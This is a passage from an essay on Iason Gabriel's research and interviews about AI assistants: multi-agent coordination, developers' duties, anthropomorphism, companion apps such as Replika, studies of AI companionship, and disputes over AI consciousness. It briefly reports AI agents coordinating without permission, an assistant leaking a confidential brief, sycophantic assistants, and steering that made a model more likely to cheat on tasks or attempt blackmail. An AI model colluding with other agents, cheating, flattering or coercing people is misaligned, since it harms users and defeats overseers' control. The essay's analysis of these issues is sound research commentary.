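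Traffic also shows why the hope is hard to realise. If most drivers keep off a road to prevent a jam, any one of them can save time by taking it. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone does well if all cooperate, but each person does better by defecting while the others cooperate. Gabriel and his co-authors think that laws can solve some of these problems. A regulator, or an agreement between developers, would have to bind every assistant and penalise violations, so that no company could attract customers by cheating on their behalf. They don't think anyone could write rules for all the other cases, such as whether to buy a ticket for a neighbourhood fireworks show that is perfectly visible from the street. In those cases, assistants would need to learn social norms and keep up as the norms change. Gabriel is probably right that coordinated assistants could do better than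 competing ones, but that alone won't make them coordinate.

Coordination could also leave some people out. Google DeepMind's outline of the Fry interview lists "agentic inequality" as a topic. In the 2024 paper, Gabriel and his co-authors worry that people with assistants will find it easier to arrange meetings with each other and will start to favour one another. They are hopeful that access can be fairly equal, partly because billionaires typically use the same search engines as people on median wages. This comparison is less reassuring for negotiation, where an assistant is valuable partly because it is better than the other side's.

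Vallor reminded Hendrix that automated agents have already caused serious coordination failures on financial markets. Gabriel and his co-authors recount that on 6 May 2010, US share indices began falling rapidly at 2.32pm and had lost a trillion dollars in value by 2.47pm. They recovered most of it within another twenty minutes. Many experts blame trading algorithms that reacted to one another's sales by selling more. The selling stopped only when a circuit breaker paused the market.

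The crash is a tough test for Gabriel's proposal, because it happened even though stock markets already had detailed rules of interaction. He and his co-authors accept the lesson and call for circuit breakers for assistants too. These would be harder to build, since an exchange can halt its own trading but nobody runs all the places where assistants interact. Successful coordination can also be dangerous. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described agents that had coordinated with one another without permission. People would therefore need to control the terms on which assistants cooperate.

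Vallor concluded that developers can work out their strategy as they go only when the stakes are low, which rules out hospitals and the power grid. Gabriel and his co-authors put more weight on learning from experience, because small laboratory experiments can't reproduce the effects of assistants on a whole society. They recommend constantly monitoring those effects, including on people who don't use assistants. The two views are compatible if developers start with restaurant bookings and move on to hospitals much later. But a general-purpose assistant is hard to confine this way, since the same system can book a restaurant table and a hospital appointment.

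Gabriel's colleagues Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) propose in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. If they are right, governing how agents interact will be a central part of alignment.

### What developers owe, and who gets a say

The 2024 paper suggests that developers of assistants may have wider duties than private companies usually accept, since companies mostly answer to their shareholders. When Hendrix asked whether today's industry could deploy such a complicated technology well, Gabriel called this a very challenging question. He said that developers learn what a technology is like before other people do, so they have a responsibility to anticipate what it could lead to. He insisted that none of the outcomes they had discussed was predetermined. He was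 betting that developers who understood the critical decisions could design better assistants, and that a wider public conversation would lead people to ask for them.

He also thought an assistant that simply flattered its users would not be viable in the long run, however attractive it seemed at first. He said the next task was to move from ethical foresight to ethical practice by turning the research into solid guidelines for building good technology.

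Vallor was less willing to rely on developers' good intentions. She said commercial incentives in the AI sector are misaligned with the outcomes people want, and she objected to the constant talk of what "we" should choose, because governments and large multinational companies have a disproportionate share of the power to choose. She wanted AI developers to become a profession with duties of care, as doctors gradually did, and thought regulation or public resistance might have to force the change. When Gabriel ended by calling for a wider conversation, she answered that people also need decision-making power, because otherwise they have "a voice, but not a say". Hendrix then closed the interview, so Gabriel did not reply.

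Gabriel's earlier answers address only part of her challenge. Knowing more than others is a good reason for developers to look ahead, but doesn't give a company a reason to act on what it finds when acting costs money. His claim about flattery is a prediction about markets, and the history of social media counts against it. His own chapter describes how online services that aim for engagement can drive polarisation, and companies have made large profits from such services for many years.

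Gabriel and colleagues make stronger proposals in writing. They recommend outside audits and suggest that regulators may need the power to make developers withdraw an assistant, much as aircraft manufacturers have to recall faulty products. These measures would change developers' incentives. Their advice to the public is weaker. They encourage people to take part in governance initiatives, hold leaders to account, learn about AI and buy from responsible developers. Most of this only lets people express their views, which seems less than the right to a say that Gabriel defended in 2020.

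### From foresight to practice

Gabriel has remained hopeful about what agents could do for their users. He told Scientific American that they could free people from mundane tasks and leave more time for relationships and personal growth. He returned to everyone else's interests in an August 2025 comment in *Nature*, *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), which begins with the question of who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. In November 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare. The airline disputed that the promise was binding, and in February 2024 a tribunal ruled against it.

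The comment also describes a lawyer who asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant sends it to people outside the in-house team, not realising that only the team should see it. It could have asked first, but an assistant that asks about everything is of little use. The comment therefore recommends that agents check in with their users before high-stakes decisions and keep logs of their actions, and that people have some means of redress when things go wrong.

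As a starting point for oversight, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues propose that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user. Developers could start applying this clear rule now. It would rule out the 50 fake bookings wherever they count as fraud, but it would probably allow the three reservations in the user's own name, because lawmakers wrote the laws with human speed and scale in mind. Gabriel and his colleagues concede that the law doesn't settle every case. If an anxious user describes worrying symptoms, for instance, general health information is helpful, but a personal diagnosis could do harm. So the agent also has to respect the user's well-being and social norms.

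The comment ends with three recommendations. Developers should test agents in realistic conditions and study their long-term effects on users, including through randomised trials. They should limit agents' permissions and release them gradually, starting with trusted testers. Developers and policymakers should also prepare for agents to interact with each other, through technical standards, shared incident reports, safety certificates and perhaps "regulatory agents" that monitor the rest.

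This is much closer to practice than anything Gabriel said in the interviews, and the last task begins to specify the interaction protocols he had asked for. It still leaves open who would issue the certificates or control the regulatory agents, and an answer to Vallor's question about power would have to settle that. Gabriel has kept working on the legal side, co-writing *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) with 16 others. One advantage of law over a company's own guidelines is that citizens of a democracy have some say in making it.

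## What makes a relationship between a person and an AI acceptable

An assistant can obey the law, treat everyone else fairly and still be bad for the person who uses it. Gabriel begins explaining how this happens with anthropomorphism, which means treating an AI as human-like or designing it so that people will. He told Hendrix that he almost considers it "a gateway question" because so many other problems follow from it.

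### From fluent language to power over the user

Some anthropomorphism is inherent in the technology. Assistants use natural language and are trained on huge amounts of human writing, so they mimic people. Gabriel and colleagues cite an analysis of dialogues commonly used for training, which found that a fifth contained statements that would seem oddly human coming from a machine, such as a claim to have cried at a movie. Developers add other human cues on purpose, including names, voices and icons that make the AI appear to be typing. People need little encouragement to treat machines as human. Some owners of Roomba robot vacuum cleaners have done the cleaning themselves so that the machine could rest.

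People who find an AI human-like tend to trust it because they feel close to it, which has little to do with how reliable it is. They then tell it things they would normally share only with a close friend, partner or relative, and sympathetic replies encourage them to share more. Some become attached and find it hard to stop using it. Gabriel's main point to Hendrix was that users also extend this trust to the technology company. The company then holds intimate information about people who are reluctant to leave, and it decides how the AI will treat them.

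Users have few ways to push back. In a friendship, someone who feels manipulated can get angry or withdraw their respect, and the other person will usually mind. Gabriel and colleagues point out that an assistant has no emotions, so these sanctions don't work on it. They might work on the company, but only if enough customers leave.

Gabriel wants developers to keep some human features in AI assistants. In Google's published text of the Fry interview, he said that being able to talk to an assistant is very helpful, and that the right persona depends on the context. But he doesn't want people to forget what kind of interaction they are in.

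### A firm rule and an open question

Gabriel firmly holds that an AI must always disclose that it is an AI and never pretend to be human. The 2024 paper bases this on autonomy, since people can't make informed decisions about an interaction if they are wrong about what they are talking to. Gabriel and colleagues wrote that there was already a near-consensus on disclosure. They also cited evidence that people are less willing to endorse health messages labelled as AI-written.

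The rule doesn't help with people who know they are talking to a machine and want friendship or intimacy from it anyway. Gabriel left that case open. He told Hendrix that if people really want human-like agents, someone will very likely build them, so he asked how to make sure users have lasting support and don't misplace their trust. The paper suggests learning from therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance.

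This approach is practical, but it takes people's wishes as given. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), which Gabriel co-wrote, describes preferences and values that change along with the relationship. If an AI companion makes its users want more AI companionship, their wanting it is a poor defence of the product.

### Four values, and where they conflict

Gabriel, Manzini, Vallor and three others wrote the paper's chapter on appropriate relationships. They set only a minimum standard, because people can reasonably disagree about what an ideal relationship with an AI would be. The standard is based on four values from human relationships, and Vallor explained these values to Hendrix.

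| Value | What it requires | How an AI can fall short | What the chapter recommends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | The relationship does the person some good, and its burdens don't consistently outweigh that good | It gives dangerous advice or produces disturbing content | Test for both before release and monitor the effects afterwards |
| Flourishing | The person can grow and live well with others | It always agrees, so the user stops questioning themselves | Study time limits, and whether to serve long-term interests or immediate wants |
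| Autonomy | The person acts on their own motives | Someone exploits the user's emotional dependence | Never design for dependence, and test for it |
| Care | The more powerful party attends to the other's needs | A company withdraws a service that people rely on | Reduce the harm if the service ends, and involve users and experts |

Vallor's example of a conflict between benefit and flourishing is an AI companion that gives its user pleasure and relieves loneliness and anxiety, but isolates them from other people. If the companion is switched off, the user may no longer know how to find support elsewhere.

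Trying to fix this creates new conflicts. A company could limit the hours an adult spends with the companion, but that would override the adult's choice. It could also make the companion less intimate, but that can hurt users who are attached to it. In early 2023, Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, introduced safety measures that made its companions treat users with less familiarity. Some users said they were heartbroken, and one compared the change to a partner having had a lobotomy.

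Gabriel and colleagues don't rank the four values. They advise a developer in Luka's position to explain the change and involve users in it, which would make the change easier on users but wouldn't remove the conflict. That makes their rule against designing for dependence especially important, since a company can follow it before anyone is attached.

### Friction, flattery and patience

Hendrix raised the subject of friction. He quoted a Replika user who was glad that a robot had no baggage, ego or family to deal with, and said that he relied on the look his wife gives him when he says something foolish. Vallor replied that designers could give users a dial for adding friction, but people would choose the kind that makes a conversation more interesting and avoid the painful kind, which she thought people often learn from. She said that people with a genetic condition that stops them feeling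 physical pain often do terrible damage to their bodies.

Gabriel's doubts about the long-term future of a flattering, or sycophantic, assistant came from asking what sort of product is worth building. The chapter explains why such an assistant is bad for the user. If everyone in your life always agreed with you, you would have little reason to examine your assumptions, and you might start to expect other people to agree with you too. Gabriel and his co-authors add that nobody is obliged to use an assistant for self-improvement, but they want people to have that option.

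Gabriel also told Hendrix that AI systems can't show authentic human emotions. When an AI offers care, it doesn't give up time or personal projects as a human caregiver would, and he thought this changed the nature of the interaction. But he passed on a point from Joel Lehman, a contributor to the chapter, that a well-designed AI could do some things better than people, such as being endlessly patient with someone who has dementia.

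This is a good example because sacrificing nothing is what lets the AI be so patient. A daughter who answers the same question for the fortieth time that day is using up energy she needs for other things. Someone with dementia also has much less to learn from friction. But the example is difficult for Gabriel's disclosure rule, because the person may forget within minutes that they are talking to a machine, and constant reminders could distress them. According to the chapter, consent is valid only if the person is capable of giving it, so in many cases a relative or doctor would have to decide.

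### The evidence on companions

In July 2024 Gabriel told Hendrix that, based on preliminary evidence, deep bonds with AI companions weren't necessarily harmful. He recalled a recent study in which 90% of Replika users believed their companions were essentially human-like. In the Fry interview that November he was more positive, saying there was "a lot of evidence that it can be a really beneficial experience". He said users had reported better mental health, and better interactions with other people because they could rehearse conversations with the AI.

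He didn't name the study, but his figure matches one in Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. In late 2021 they surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. They recruited the students by email from a list of the app's users and paid them $20 each. 90% described Replika as human-like and 62% described it as software, so at least half described it as both. Gabriel's summary leaves out the software descriptions and extends the result from students to Replika users in general.

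The students' reports were mostly encouraging. About 63% described at least one positive outcome, and 30 students volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Among the others, 23% said it had stimulated their relationships with people, 8% said it had displaced them, and the rest reported neither effect. But the survey can't show that Replika caused the improvements, because Maples and colleagues had no control group, relied on what users said about themselves, and excluded anyone who had given up on Replika within a month. Such apps may also be unreliable in an emergency. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, cites a study of 29 commercially available chatbot agents in which none responded adequately to a crisis.

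*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable.

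That result is weak evidence because participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot. Their evidence about topics is better because they assigned people to topic groups at random. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose freely, but also less dependent. The study did not directly test companion apps, which about 70% of the participants had never used.

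Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, addressed the question more directly by varying how much an AI behaved like a companion. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have lived experiences. In the main trial 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

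At first, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. People also became more attached to the warmer versions, but after a month the warmer versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. About 23% of participants wanted their AI more over time while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person would show this pattern.

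These results partly support Gabriel's doubts about the sycophantic assistant. Warmth isn't the same as flattery, but its appeal did fade, as he would expect. However, people who had used the warmer versions were more interested in AI companionship afterwards, so a company could keep its customers even as they enjoyed the product less. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study of AI, so knowing they were talking to an AI didn't prevent attachment.

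In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied people who had chosen a companion app themselves. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who kept up more intensive or confiding relationships with chatbots had slightly lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. But Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so isolation may instead have led people to chatbots. The users who dropped out may also have fared differently.

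Gabriel's modest claim that companion use isn't necessarily harmful still holds, because the average harms in these studies are small or uncertain. His more positive statement to Fry has held up less well, because in the best experiment so far, four weeks with a warm AI didn't improve people's health. Some people may still benefit a great deal, including very lonely people, whom Kirk's general sample wasn't designed to study. The evidence supports the safeguards he proposed to Fry, such as check-ins and an AI that sometimes pushes back, more than it supports his optimism about the benefits.

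### When a company changes or closes the service

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. According to Gabriel and colleagues, the authority objected that Luka had no measures for checking users' ages and that Replika's replies could conflict with the protections Italian law gives children and vulnerable people.

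Gabriel and colleagues distinguish between trusting an assistant and trusting its developer. Replika's users had reason to think about both, because they could not infer from a companion's apparent kindness how its developer, Luka, would handle what they confided.

Protecting users' private information can conflict with Gabriel's wish for lasting support for users who are attached to an AI companion. The companion can remember a user only if the company keeps their old conversations. Deleting those conversations would protect the user's privacy, but it would also end the relationship as they knew it.

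The most respectful solution would be to ask users, more than once, what should happen to their conversations. This would fit the chapter's argument that accepting terms and conditions at the start isn't always enough, since people often don't read them and can't foresee how they will come to use the AI. People can also depend on an assistant for practical help. In the chapter's example, a visually impaired person relies on their assistant to get around the city, so they don't sign up for a programme that would help them do this. If the developer then withdraws the assistant, they may have no help. Gabriel and his co-authors say that developers should protect users when a service closes, but a developer that has run out of money can do little.

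### Disagreement over AI consciousness

Gabriel's 2024 paper treats these relationships as one-sided. It describes users' sense of responsibility for an AI's well-being as a false notion that may lead them to sacrifice time and money for needs that aren't real. In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), Bales and Gabriel consider what society should do if many people reject that view. They argue that future disagreement about whether AI systems are conscious could be deep and hard to resolve.

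In their account, some people form emotional bonds with AI and come to believe it is conscious, while others find the idea absurd. This leads to a moral disagreement, because a conscious AI might have claims on people that a tool doesn't. The disagreement then becomes political, because people with opposite beliefs have to live under the same rules for AI.

Kirk and colleagues' experiment supports the first step. After a month, people who had talked to the warmer versions scored about 5 points higher on the belief that AI really is conscious, although most participants still thought it wasn't. A single conversation had no clear effect on that belief.

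Public figures were already disagreeing about whether AI systems are conscious by June 2026, as Will, Mitch and colleagues describe in that month's Digital Minds Newsletter. Pope Leo XIV had written that AI systems don't undergo experiences or feel joy or pain. The biologist Richard Dawkins had decided after three days of conversation that Anthropic's model Claude was conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that no available test could settle the question.

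Bales and Gabriel don't try to settle it either. They want continuing public deliberation, so that people who disagree about consciousness might still find an overlapping consensus on policies for AI. Where that fails, people might reach compromises that give each side something. Bales and Gabriel hope this will prevent both open conflict and quiescence, in which the disagreement goes quiet but stays unresolved. They admit that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain, and say it depends on mutual respect and "democratic hope".

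Any precautions that came out of this would probably be modest, because people who think the idea is absurd would have to accept them too. The newsletter reports that Anthropic researchers found 171 internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that work somewhat like emotions. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on tasks or attempt blackmail, and strengthening the one for calm made this less likely. The researchers suggested that treating models as if they had emotions might make them safer, without claiming that the model feels anything. People who believe in AI consciousness could support this precaution for the model's sake, and sceptics could still support it for safety.

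This is consistent with what Gabriel told Hendrix in 2024, when he was talking about the systems of the time and about human emotions. An AI could in principle be conscious without having emotions like ours. But his approach has changed. The 2024 paper treats a user's concern for an AI's feelings as a mistake that developers should help prevent, whereas Bales and Gabriel treat people with such beliefs as fellow citizens who deserve to be heard.

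The two approaches are hard to combine in practice. If developers design AI to discourage belief in its consciousness, they take a side in the dispute. If they make it warmer, they also influence the dispute and may profit from the attachment that follows. Mutual respect among citizens would not remove that influence, because developers would already have shaped some of the beliefs people bring to the dispute.
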